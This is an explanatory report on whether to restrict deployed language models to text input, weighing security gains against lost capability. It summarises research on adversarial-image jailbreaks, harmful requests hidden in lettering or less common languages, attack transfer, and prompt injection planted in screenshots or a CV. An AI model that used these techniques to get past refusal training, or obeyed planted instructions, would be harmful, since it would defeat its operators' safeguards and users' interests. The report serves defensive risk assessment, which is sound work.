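# Restricting language models to text input: policy options, security gains and lost capability

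## How language models read images and sound, and why text-only input is considered

A language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to follow the text it is given. It answers questions or holds a conversation by repeating that step. Many current models also accept images, and some accept sound and video. Each kind of input is called a modality, and a model that accepts more than one is multimodal. Suppose a company that sells home routers runs its help desk on a multimodal model. Customers type questions and get typed answers, but they can also attach a photograph of the router's lights or a screenshot of an error message. Few do, and someone on the security team asks whether the company should switch off image upload.

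It is reasonable to ask whether language models should accept only text, because every input a system accepts gives an attacker another place to feed something in. Security specialists call these places, taken together, the attack surface. How much image input adds to it depends on how the model processes images.

### Text and pictures in one sequence

When a customer types a message, a component called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list. Meta's technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) gives a list of 202,048 entries for a model designed for consumer hardware, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 262,000 for the Gemma 4 family. The model looks up each token in a table that has one row of numbers, called a vector, for each entry (6,656 numbers per row in Muse Glimmer). A message of twenty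 tokens therefore becomes twenty vectors from that table, and no typed message can produce a vector that isn't in the table.

Pictures usually reach the language model through a separate neural network, the vision encoder, which divides each picture into small squares and computes a vector for each square. A smaller connecting network then converts these vectors into the format that the language model takes as input. Muse Glimmer's encoder cuts a picture of 448 by 448 pixels into squares 14 pixels wide, which makes 32 × 32 = 1,024 squares. It then merges them four at a time, leaving 16 × 16 = 256 vectors for the language model. Larger pictures can take up to 4,096 vectors.

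Engineers call these vectors visual tokens, which misleadingly suggests that they are discrete. *Sema* (2026), which describes a way of sending media to AI systems in real time, calls it a common misconception that models take in every modality as discrete tokens. *LatentLens* (2026) defines a text token as one row of a |V| × d matrix, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and d is the length of each vector. It defines an image vector as proj(v), the result of applying a learned function to the encoder's output v. The image vector does not have to match any row of the matrix, and a slight change in the picture changes the vector only slightly.

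The system then puts the image vectors from the customer's photograph and the text vectors from the customer's words into one sequence, and the same layers of the language model process both. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as typical of current models.

Some recent models have no separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 feeds each 48-by-48-pixel square of an image into the language model through a single matrix multiplication. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) found that the early layers of this model and another, Inkling-Small, had learned to do the encoder's work. In Gemma, the first 12 of 48 layers processed a recording almost identically whatever text or picture came with it. An operator who wants text-only input can leave a separate encoder uninstalled,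 but in an encoder-free model most of the machinery for reading pictures is the language model itself.

Language models take in sound much as they take in pictures. The smaller Gemma 4 models cut a recording into 40-millisecond pieces, measure how much energy each piece has in different bands of pitch, and pass these measurements through an audio encoder, which produces continuous vectors for the language model. Inkling-Small is an exception because it first rounds its sound measurements to a limited set of levels. Video usually enters as a series of still frames, often with a soundtrack. *OmniEncoder* (2026) takes in 25 frames of video a second and keeps the detailed picture content of only two of them. Most of what applies to images should therefore apply to video too, though video gives attackers many more images to use.

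### Why pixels are easier to manipulate than words

An attacker who has a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can compute a gradient to find out whether slightly increasing each number in the input would make a wanted answer more or less likely. The attacker can apply these changes directly to an image, because each colour value of a pixel has 256 levels and can shift by one or two without anyone noticing. The gradient is far less useful for text, because no word is a small step away from "router", and moving in the gradient's direction usually leads to a point that matches no token. The attacker has to swap whole tokens and test the results.

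Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compare the number of possible image and text inputs in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. In one model they attacked, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels took up 32 token positions. Each pixel has three colour values, so there are 256^(3×224×224), or roughly 10^362,507, such pictures. Thirty-two text tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow (10^4)^32 = 10^128 combinations. They also ran a text search towards the same goal for the same number of steps, and it took about 12 times as much computation as the image search. The smoothness of the image space probably matters more than its size, since an attacker who could only search blindly would gain little from an enormous space.

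Text input is not necessarily safe. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that altered images worked as attacks on open models where the automatic text attacks of the time mostly failed. To test the text attacks themselves, they used brute force on a small model to find texts that produced a chosen output, then gave two search methods the same problems, which were now known to have solutions. The better method failed on nearly 90% of them. The earlier failures therefore reflected weak search methods rather than robust models, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would come. The security gained by removing image input depends largely on how far text attacks have caught up with image attacks since then.

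Developers train models to refuse harmful requests mostly with written examples. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini write in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) that multimodal models typically inherit their safety from the text model inside them and get little safety training of their own, because unsafe examples with pictures are harder to collect.

*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 972 samples from a safety benchmark, each in a text version and a version that combined text with a picture. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and four open models all refused the harmful requests less often in the picture version. Vagueness in the picture versions is unlikely to explain this, because two models acting as judges found the same intent in at least 97% of the pairs. In the open models, harmful text produced internal states in a region associated with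 refusal, while harmful picture inputs mostly produced states outside it. When the researchers pushed the internal state of a picture input into that region, the model refused, even if the input was harmless. The models evidently still have the refusal behavior they learned from text, but harmful picture inputs often fail to trigger it.

However, *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that some models refuse borderline requests more often when an unrelated image is attached, by 23 to 51 percentage points where the shift was large. Other models showed no such effect. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues moved part of the harmful request into the image, while *The Uncontrolled Variable* kept the request in the text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Five of the ten models it covers refused harmful text more than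 90% of the time whatever image came with it, but nine of the ten refused a harmful image paired with a harmless question less than 26% of the time. Models seem to be weakest at refusing when they have to get the harmful meaning from the image.

### Four routes of harm

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse, and that succeeds. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them, often at the user's expense. Carlini and colleagues also distinguish between a malicious user and a malicious third party. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, instead counts jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection and calls the third-party kind "indirect". The narrower usage is more useful for the router company, because a customer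 misusing the help desk and an outsider turning it against a customer are different problems.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to a model. A taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, summarised by the OECD, classes attackers by their capabilities, access and knowledge. Researchers usually call access white-box when the attacker has the weights, and black-box when the attacker can only send inputs and read answers. Gray-box access lies between the two, as when the attacker knows the encoder but not the rest of the model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), a survey of the field, tabulates 65 works, of which 36 assumed black-box access and 16 white-box. Images or video featured in 58 of the works and audio in only nine, so claims about sound rest on much less evidence.

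Adversarial images are the attack route that depends most on pixel values being continuous. An attacker computes the pixels of a picture to push the model towards a chosen output, and the result may look like an ordinary photograph. Qi and colleagues computed one from only 66 hateful sentences, and it made models comply with many other harmful instructions, including kinds the sentences didn't cover. In this case the attacker is the user, who attaches the picture to their own request.

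A third party can also use an adversarial image by placing it where someone else's model will read it. In NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a model was given a picture of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go, and small changes to the picture made it answer "go". The demonstration assumed full access to the model and the question. An outsider often controls only part of what the model sees, such as an advertisement in a screenshot, and NVIDIA found that altered patches like this are brittle and tend to fail when their position or the lighting shifts.

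To compute such an image directly, an attacker needs the model's weights, which anyone can download for an open model. For a closed model, the attacker has to compute the image on a similar open model and hope it works on the closed one too, which it sometimes does. Developers reuse published encoders, and Jain and colleagues cite attacks that required knowledge of only the encoder.

A user can also put the forbidden request into the picture. The words may appear as lettering in the image, or the typed question may ask about "the object shown" and leave the picture to supply what the object is. This takes no mathematics or knowledge of the model, and the attacker is always the user. Models refuse some of these requests. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, pictures containing harmful lettering drew more refusals than other harmful pictures, apparently because reading the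 words triggers the refusal behavior the model learned from text. Harmful requests can also be spoken. Jain and colleagues describe studies in which spoken requests got past audio models, and did so more often when the language or accent varied.

Prompt injection does not require the user's cooperation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The recruiter is honest, and the candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system beyond a way to get material to the model. The same line could appear in a picture or a recording. For example, a router customer might upload a screenshot of a web page without noticing that it contains an instruction to the help desk's model.

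According to David C, such attacks work because current language models only predict the next token and enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Picture vectors join the same sequence as the text, so nothing in the design gives them lower priority. The damage depends on what the model can do. A help desk that only answers questions may give a misleading answer, while one that can issue refunds or open customer accounts lets the attacker do those things. Refusing images removes some places to hide an instruction but leaves others, such as the text of the CV in the example.

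The last of the four routes bypasses the model. Photographs and recordings arrive as compressed files, which ordinary software, called a decoder, must unpack into pixels or sound before an encoder can process them. If the decoder has a programming error, a file built to exploit it may run the attacker's commands on the company's server. The classic example is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. David C lists buffer overflows among the faults that let a system execute data as if it were instructions. The attacker, who may be the user or a third party whose file a user passes on, needs some knowledge of the decoder's flaws and a way to get the file to it, but does not need access to the model.

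All four families of attack in the survey by Jain and colleagues target the model, so decoder flaws fall under ordinary software security instead. Programmers can correct the faulty code, and some processors can enforce the separation of data from instructions in memory. Prompt injection has no such remedy, and David C doubts that anyone will ever achieve the same separation inside a language model.

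### What a text-only restriction covers

A text-only restriction is a rule or technical setting that lets text, but no pixels or sound, reach the deployed model. It applies to a particular deployment and doesn't limit what the model can do elsewhere, so the router company could impose it on a model that reads pictures for the supplier's other customers.

Hiding the upload button may not be enough to meet the definition. If the help desk's model also opens web pages or operates a computer, it may receive screenshots, which are image input even if no customer has sent a picture. The company could also keep the button and still comply, by having a separate program describe each picture in writing and pass only the description to the main model. An adversarial image aimed at the main model would then never reach it. However, the decoder would still open the file, and an instruction written in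 the picture could still come through as text. The company would also have to decide how to treat some formats, especially PDFs, which can contain text, pictures of text or both.

Restricting a model's input to text also differs from limiting its output. Developers specify the two separately. Muse Glimmer, for example, accepts text and images but produces only text. In a product description, "text-only model" can therefore mean that the model accepts only text or that it produces only text. Limits on output include a ban on generating pictures, a second model that checks each answer, and a rule that a person must approve every refund. They take effect after the model has read its input. The router company's help desk already answers only in text, but this does little to protect it from hostile pictures. A picture can still lead the model to write forbidden help or a planted falsehood, and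 an attack on a flaw in the image decoder can do damage before the model answers.

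## Estimating how much risk text-only input removes

The case against image input began in 2023 with two teams' attacks on open models. Carlini and colleagues took opening questions from a public set of ordinary conversations, attached a picture of random noise to each, and adjusted the pixels for up to 500 steps to make the model start its reply with a toxic phrase they had picked in advance. This worked every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. The better of two text attacks, which could alter 30 tokens, got Vicuna, the safety-trained text model inside Mini GPT-4, to produce the chosen phrase in at most 8% of attempts.

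These percentages are attack success rates, the share of attempts that meet a stated definition of success, and they depend a good deal on that definition. Carlini and colleagues counted any reply containing the toxic phrase as a success for the attacker, even if the model swore at the user and then said it was joking.

In a harder test, Qi and colleagues wrote 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten replies to each from MiniGPT-4 and read the replies by hand. With a harmless picture attached, the model complied between 20% and 50% of the time, depending on the category. A computed picture whose pixels could take any value raised compliance to 91% for disinformation, compared with 69% for a computed text string of the same length in tokens. The figures for the picture and the string were 84% and 24% for violence and crime, 79% and 59% for attacks on particular groups, and 63% and 27% for hostility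 to humanity in general. For violence and crime, the model complied less often with the string than with the harmless picture.

They also ran an automated test on 1,225 prompts meant to provoke toxic text. Toxic replies rose from 35% with no attack to 67% with the most effective picture and 55% with the text string. An attacker who could send MiniGPT-4 only text would therefore still have achieved about three-fifths of the increase that the picture produced.

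When attackers switch to text because another modality is closed, this is called substitution. Because of substitution, counting the image attacks that a text-only restriction would block is a poor way to estimate its value. The risk removed is the difference between what attackers achieve with every input open and what they achieve with text alone. In 2023 that difference looked large for open models.

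### Computed images against closed models

Both teams had the weights of the models they attacked. Against a closed model, an attacker depends on transfer, meaning that a picture computed on one model also works on another. Qi and colleagues found partial transfer among three open models. A picture computed on MiniGPT-4 raised toxic replies from 34.2% to 57.5% in InstructBLIP, which contains the same text model. It raised them only from 9.2% to 17.9% in a version of LLaVA with a different text model.

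Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for transfer on a much larger scale. They used more than 40 open models with different encoders, text models and training, and computed pictures on one model at a time or on eight at once. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were. Every picture jailbroke the models it was computed on but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or text model.

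Pictures transferred only between near-copies. In one test, the team used models that started out identical and then trained on overlapping data. A picture computed on the first model raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 88% on the first model itself. Pictures computed on an early version of a model lost most of their effect as its training continued. When the team computed a picture on eight near-copies of a target model, the target's score came close to the maximum. The exception was a target whose training had followed a different sequence of stages, where the picture did not transfer at all.

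Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that these images may fail to transfer because there are so many possible images, roughly 10^2,000,000 compared with about 10^100 strings of 20 text tokens. A search can therefore quickly find an image that works on the models it was optimized against without exploiting any weakness that other models share. If this is right, the huge number of possible images helps attackers who have a model's weights but hinders those who don't. Text strings may behave differently. They cite earlier work in which strings computed on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, though they also cite contrary evidence.

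For a company that rents a closed model, these results suggest that computed images add little to the risk that text already carries. But this is an inference, because Schaeffer and colleagues tested only open models. They also looked only for images that would work with many different requests, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. They explicitly don't claim that transfer attacks are impossible. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) describes jailbreak images that were computed with the help of open models and got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model. The risk from computed images is real but probably small for most closed deployments.

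A company that runs an open model itself is in a worse position, because an attacker can download the same weights. Fine-tuning the model on the company's own help-desk conversations may not help much, since the result is still nearly the same model. For such a company, restricting input to text removes an attack that works almost every time. The attacker can still use the weights to compute adversarial text, but that method was clearly weaker in 2023.

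### The same attack with and without a picture

Many jailbreaks are persuasive writing, with or without an image, that an attacker can produce without computing anything. The most useful evidence about them comes from matched comparisons, in which researchers try the same scheme as text alone and as text with an image.

For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), Ford, Van Doren and Dix had 26 experienced testers write 726 prompts that sought help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behavior. Half the prompts included an image, and each of these had a text-only counterpart that used the same strategy, such as role-play. The researchers sent the prompts to four models. Seventeen people rated the 2,904 answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model or kind of prompt had produced them. Any rating above 1 counted as a success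 for the attacker. Attacks succeeded in 35% of ratings for text-only prompts and about 30% for prompts with images, although the researchers had expected images to help.

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four newer models. It reused the 363 scenarios, each with and without an image, and added professional translations into Mexican Spanish. Nine raters per language produced 52,272 ratings in all. In English, the success rate was 28.8% for text and 26.7% for text with an image. The table gives the rates for each model in both studies.

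| Model | English, text (%) | English, text and image (%) | Spanish, text (%) | Spanish, text and image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025 study) | 30.1 | 8.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (2025 study) | 14.3 | 7.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pixtral 12B (2025 study) | 63.6 | 61.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen VL Plus (2025 study) | 31.9 | 45.4 | not tested | not tested |
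| GPT-5 (2026 study) | 17.7 | 18.6 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2026 study) | 11.6 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Pixtral Large (2026 study) | 55.4 | 45.5 | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen Omni (2026 study) | 30.5 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 34.8 |

The averages hide large differences between the older models. GPT-4o was far more vulnerable to text, while Qwen VL Plus was more vulnerable to images. These gaps had almost closed in the newer GPT and Qwen models. Pixtral Large was the only newer model with a clear difference in English, and it was more vulnerable to text. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of modality. Replacing Pixtral Large with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have cut the success rate of English text attacks from 55.4% to 11.6%, a far larger reduction than any restriction on images could have achieved.

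A rating of 2 means only "mildly harmful", so many of the successes were minor, but this doesn't seem to have affected the comparison between text and images. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count in the 2025 data, the difference keeps the same direction for all four models. GPT-4o, for example, falls to 15.4% for text and 3.4% with images, and Qwen VL Plus to 16.7% and 24.3%. The rates are also shares of individual ratings, so 17.7% for GPT-5 doesn't mean that 17.7% of the prompts worked. And because the researchers reached the models through their providers' public interfaces, the figures may partly reflect the providers' filters.

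The mix of images is a more serious limitation. Models seem to be weakest when they have to get the harmful meaning from the picture, but 211 of the 363 image prompts paired harmful text with a harmless picture. Another 89 had text inside the image, and only 63 used a harmful image with a harmless or ambiguous caption. The mix can't be the whole explanation, because scenarios with a harmful image did no better overall in 2026 than scenarios with a harmless one.

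Both studies also used single messages written by hand. Neither tested computed images or long conversations in which an attacker keeps pressing until the model complies. They measure what a capable person achieves on average with a first message, which may be much less than a persistent attacker achieves with the best method available.

### Experiments in which images did better

In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They sent each request alone, then with an unrelated harmless picture, and then with attack images of five published designs, none of which requires access to the model's weights. An automated judge scored each answer for refusal, detail and persuasiveness, and answers that scored at least half the maximum counted as successes.

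| Model | Request alone (%) | With a harmless picture (%) | Weakest to strongest attack image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0 to 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0 to 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 13 to 90 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.7 | 4.8 | 29 to 96 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.6 | 10.9 | 39 to 84 |

The success of an attack image depends on both its design and the model, and attaching an arbitrary picture achieves nothing. Images with plain lettering never worked on GPT-4o but worked 73% of the time on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Images with disguised lettering worked more than 80% of the time on GPT-4o and at most 2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four of the five designs almost never worked on Claude, but the fifth, made up of many small pictures, worked 32% of the time.

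Chen and colleagues also tested which features of an image matter. On Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing pictures related to the request with unrelated ones of the same kind lowered the attack success rate by 12 percentage points, but the other models showed no clear effect. Some trivial details made a bigger difference. On Gemma-3-4B, two versions of one design that differed in padding and borders succeeded 60% and 41% of the time. An operator who tests only one version of an attack could therefore misjudge a model by almost 20 points.

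How much risk text-only input removes also depends on the language of the request. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) tested harmful requests in English and six other languages on three models, both as typed text and as images of plain black text on a white background. On GPT-4.1 mini, Slovenian requests succeeded 2% of the time when typed and 21% as images. The rates were 1% and 32% in Valencian, but only 1% and 5% in English. On Llama 4 Scout, English requests succeeded more often when typed (11%) than as images (4%).

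Derner and Batistič also put a well-known jailbreak instruction in front of both forms, so the better text method can be compared with the better image method. In English, text reached 1% and image 5% on GPT-4.1 mini, text 21% and image 14% on Llama 4 Scout, and both 5% on Qwen2-VL. In Slovenian, the image method scored 15 to 19 points higher on all three models. These figures probably understate how effective text attacks can be, because the researchers tried only one old jailbreak. Machine translation may also have changed the requests. Still, a router company with customers in Slovenia appears to have more to gain from text-only input than one with customers in the United States.

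Ford and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend. When testers switched from English to Spanish, role-play and other verbal tricks became less effective, while prompts with harmful images became more effective relative to other attacks. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which they say teaches models to respond to English rhetoric in particular. However, images gave attackers no overall advantage in Spanish, so the effect may be strong only in languages with less training data.

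### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement probably arises because the teams used different baselines. Chen and colleagues compared image attacks with bare requests that used no attack technique, while Ford and colleagues compared them with text attacks. Both teams tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GPT-4o, bare requests succeeded 1.3% of the time and the testers' persuasive writing succeeded 30.1% of the time. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 0.6% and 11.6%. The requests and scoring also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but it very likely explains much of it. An attacker who has lost image input will not go back to bare requests, so the right baseline for a decision about text-only input is a good text attack.

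The image attacks also differed in quality. On GPT-4o, image prompts from Ford and colleagues' testers succeeded 8.4% of the time, while the best published design reached 83%. Researchers had refined the published designs until they worked, whereas the testers wrote prompts of widely varying quality. A fair comparison would test the best image attack against the best text attack, with equal effort put into each. None of these studies does that for a current model, though Qi and colleagues came closest in 2023 with one small open model. Some of the designs Chen and colleagues tested also disguise words in ways that a typed message could imitate, and how well they would work without the image is unknown.

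Differences in scoring explain a smaller part of the gap between studies. Ford and colleagues used human raters and counted mild harm. Chen and colleagues used an automated judge that matched human labels 80% of the time and gave success rates up to 18 points different from another judge's. Differences of a few points between studies therefore mean little, but a judge's errors can't explain a gap as large as the one between 1% and 83%.

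On this evidence, images add almost nothing to the average handwritten attack in English on a recent model. They may add a great deal for an attacker who knows the published attack designs, especially against a small open model or in a less common language. The decision depends most on how much images add for a skilled attacker who also knows the best text attacks, and these experiments don't establish that.

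### A worked example of substitution

The rates for GPT-5 show how substitution affects an estimate. Let p_T be the chance that one text attempt succeeds and p_I the chance that one image attempt does. Suppose an attacker makes two attempts and the outcomes are independent, so that the first reveals nothing about the second. With one attempt of each kind, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p_T)(1 − p_I).

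If the company closes image input and the attacker makes two text attempts instead, the chance is

1 − (1 − p_T)².

For GPT-5 in English, p_T is 0.177 and p_I is 0.186. The first formula gives 1 − 0.823 × 0.814 = 33.0%, and the second gives 1 − 0.823² = 32.3%. The restriction lowers the attacker's chance of success by only 0.7 percentage points, even though it blocks every image attack. If the attacker didn't replace the image attempt with a second text attempt, the chance would fall to 17.7%. Ignoring substitution would therefore overstate the reduction in risk by a factor of about twenty.

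The result is different for the older Qwen VL Plus, where p_T = 0.319 and p_I = 0.454. An attacker who makes one text attempt and one image attempt succeeds 62.8% of the time, compared with 53.6% for two text attempts, a difference of 9.2 points. In general, this difference is (1 − p_T)(p_I − p_T), so it depends mainly on how far image attacks outperform text attacks. An attacker who knew that images worked better on Qwen VL Plus would send two of them and succeed 70.2% of the time. The restriction would lower that attacker's success rate by 16.6 points.

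For GPT-4o, where text attacks did much better, the formula gives a negative number, because one attempt of each kind succeeds 36.0% of the time and two text attempts succeed 51.1% of the time. Removing image input would push a badly informed attacker towards the more effective method, though it wouldn't make the model itself any weaker. The restriction wouldn't affect an attacker who already knew that text worked better, since they would have used it for both attempts anyway.

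The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which they almost certainly aren't. Some requests succeed in nearly any form, and others never do. In the 2026 study by Ford and colleagues, the scenario explained more of the variation in results than the choice of model did. A scenario one standard deviation easier than average had nearly six times the odds of success.

Without this assumption, the two published rates are compatible with a restriction that removes very little of the risk and with one that halves it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the outcome depends entirely on the request, so a request that fails once as text always fails as text. A second text attempt then adds nothing, and the attacker's chance with text stays at 17.7% for GPT-5. If image input succeeds on the same requests as text and a few more, access to both raises the chance to 18.6%, and the restriction removes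 0.9 percentage points. If image input succeeds only where text fails, access to both raises the chance to 17.7 + 18.6 = 36.3%, and the restriction removes 18.6 points.

To narrow this range, an operator needs to know how often an image works on a request for which text has failed. Average rates for each modality don't show this, and neither does the statistical model that Ford and colleagues used, because it gives each scenario a single level of difficulty for both text and images. But they have published their ratings, and each scenario appears in both forms, so anyone could count the scenarios in which only the image version succeeded. An operator can do the same with its own tests if it records the result for each request as well as the averages.

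If attempts were independent, an attacker making ten text attempts on GPT-5 would succeed at least once 85.7% of the time, compared with 86.5% for five text and five non-text attempts. The choice of modality would therefore make almost no difference to a persistent attacker. In practice, an attacker who keeps trying learns from each refusal, but also gives the company more chances to notice and close the account.

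### Prompt injection

These rates do not measure prompt injection and are a poor guide to it. An injected instruction may ask for something that looks harmless, such as approving a refund, so the model's training to refuse harmful requests may never be triggered.

Substitution also works differently. A user who can't send a picture can type, but a third party can use only the material that someone else passes to the model. Suppose that n hostile pictures would reach the router company's help desk in a year, and that a share s_I of them would succeed. After the restriction, some customers will copy the words from their screenshots into the chat. If a share r of the hostile instructions comes back in this way, and a share s_T of those succeeds, the number of successful injections that the restriction prevents is

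n × (s_I − r × s_T).

If instructions work equally well as images and as text, and half of them come back as text, the restriction prevents half of the successful image injections. The share r will be high for pictures that mostly show text, such as screenshots and scanned letters. It will be close to zero for X-rays or photographs of damaged goods, because customers can't copy them into words, so the restriction prevents almost all injections through those images. An instruction in faint lettering is also less likely to come back as text, because the customer may never notice it.

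Computed images are probably not the main concern here if the model is closed. Schaeffer and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to compute images that would control models in ways other than jailbreaking, and those images also failed to transfer. An instruction written in ordinary letters avoids this problem because it works on any model that reads and obeys it. Carlini and colleagues point out that a third party may face tighter constraints than a malicious user, who has no need to hide anything. The position of the attack can also matter, and a third party often can't control it. On LLaMA, a chat model without safety training, their better text method succeeded 61% of the time when its tokens came after the user's question but only 2% when they came before it.

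In their survey, Jain and colleagues count 14 works whose main aim was to take control of a model's behavior or instructions, compared with 21 on safety and jailbreaks. A company whose model can issue refunds or open accounts therefore shouldn't take a low jailbreak rate as reassurance. It would do better to put the same harmless test instructions in the kinds of pictures its customers send and in typed messages, then compare the results.

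### Sound and file flaws

There is even less evidence on audio. Ford and colleagues tested only still images and say audio may fail in different ways. Qi and colleagues expected attacks like theirs to exist for audio too. An operator who runs an open audio model should probably assume that a recording computed to attack it can succeed. The image results don't settle whether such recordings would transfer to closed models.

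Anyone who can speak a harmful request can also type it, so removing audio input reduces risk only to the extent that speaking a request achieves something that typing the same words does not. Accent and language seem to have such an effect, but nobody knows enough to give a single percentage for audio. It is better to estimate a range that starts near zero and to test the particular model.

Flaws in the software that decodes images and recordings are the one risk for which attackers' ability to switch to text hardly matters. Typed messages never pass through that software, so attackers can't exploit its flaws by typing. If no part of the system opens such files, a text-only restriction removes this risk completely.

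## Counting what users lose without images, audio and video

When a router company disables image upload, a customer loses something only if the picture would have given the model more information than the customer can type. Someone changing a Wi-Fi password doesn't need a picture. A customer with an error message can copy out the words, but may leave out a code that matters. If a router has a scorched socket, the customer may not know which visible details are important, so a typed description is a poor substitute for a photograph.

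Losses have to be counted by task, because the same file can be essential for one question and unnecessary for another. A text-only model can use the written report to tell a patient what a radiologist concluded from an X-ray, but it can't tell a doctor what the X-ray shows if nobody has written a report.

To put a number on the loss, let n_i be the number of requests of kind i that would have come with a picture, a_i the share the model would have handled well with the picture, and b_i the share it handles well with the best text the user can supply instead. The restriction costs

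Σ n_i × (a_i − b_i)

well-handled requests. Suppose the help desk has 1,000 conversations a month and 60 of them include a picture. In 30 the picture shows an error message, and the model solves 80% of the problems whether it sees the message or reads it. In 20, a typed description lowers the rate from 80% to 50%. In the last 10 it lowers the rate from 80% to 10%. The company then loses 0 + 6 + 7 = 13 solved problems a month, far fewer than the 60 pictures it turns away. Benchmarks usually supply a_i, the score with the picture, and say little about b_i.

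### Charts, drawings and documents

Current models are useful for reading technical pictures, provided they can work on the pictures with software. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) gives scores for that model and two predecessors on three tests. Each model took each test with and without tools. The tools were a workspace containing the file and standard software, plus a tool for cropping images.

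| Test | Tools | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography (specialized charts) | without | 29.6% | 36.6% | 42.6% |
| Chartography | with | 83.0% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD (engineering parts) | without | 0.366 | 0.376 | 0.437 |
| BenchCAD | with | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | without | 83.4% | 82.7% | 85.4% |
| GDP.pdf | with | 85.5% | 87.1% | 85.1% |

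Chartography has 100 tasks on reading charts such as survival curves, contour maps and wind roses, and experts set an acceptable range for each answer. How much a user loses under a text-only restriction depends on whether they have the data behind the chart. Most charts began as a table of numbers, and an analyst who still has the table can paste it in and will probably get a better answer than the picture would have given. A reader who has only the printed chart loses the model's help in reading it.

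In the BenchCAD task, a model sees a machine part from several angles and writes a program that builds it. The score is the volume shared by the built part and the real one, divided by the volume they cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1. Few people could describe an irregular bracket in words well enough for a model to rebuild it. About half of BenchCAD's part families follow published specification tables, so for those an engineer might need to give only the name of the standard and a size. For a custom part with no written dimensions, the task is impossible without images.

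The large gains from tools make the loss harder to estimate. Some of the gain comes from looking at enlarged crops, which a text-only restriction would forbid. Some may come from programs that measure the picture and return numbers, and a text-only model could in principle still use those programs. Anthropic's scores don't separate the two gains. A company that kept such programs would also keep the risk from flaws in image decoders.

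GDP.pdf consists of 100 requests about documents from ten fields, including insurance, law and healthcare. The score is the share of an expert's criteria that the answer meets. Typical tasks involve a dosage table that runs over several pages or a clause buried in an appendix. Much of this material is already text, so the models may not have needed to see the pages to get their high scores.

OfficeQA Pro allows a rough comparison between giving a model images of pages and giving it their extracted text. Its 133 questions require a model to find the right tables in old US Treasury bulletins and calculate an answer. Anthropic gave its models the extracted text, and Mythos 5 scored 67.1%. Databricks, the company behind the test, had Fable 5 read the documents as images, and it scored 57.9%. The two models are nearly the same, and the one given text scored about 9 points higher, a difference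 of 12 questions. But the companies also ran the models with different software, and Anthropic warns that scores on this test are very sensitive to that software. The result suggests that with good text extraction, a text-only model can still do most work on printed tables and may even do it better. This doesn't apply to pages where the answer depends on a stamp, a signature or a handwritten correction.

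Users also can't lose an ability that the model doesn't have. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could solve many picture problems that the previous year's best models could not, but that they reasoned about geometry at the level of young children. Newer models have since appeared, and the Chartography scores show that parts of this weakness are shrinking fast. A company that decides against images because models read them badly should therefore repeat the test with each new model.

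Some work needs a continuous supply of images that typing can't replace. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's report on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Fable 5.2 did better than the other frontier models tested with the same software, and better than most systems built specifically for robots. Without the camera images, the model would not know where the arms or the objects were, unless other sensors reported their positions in numbers.

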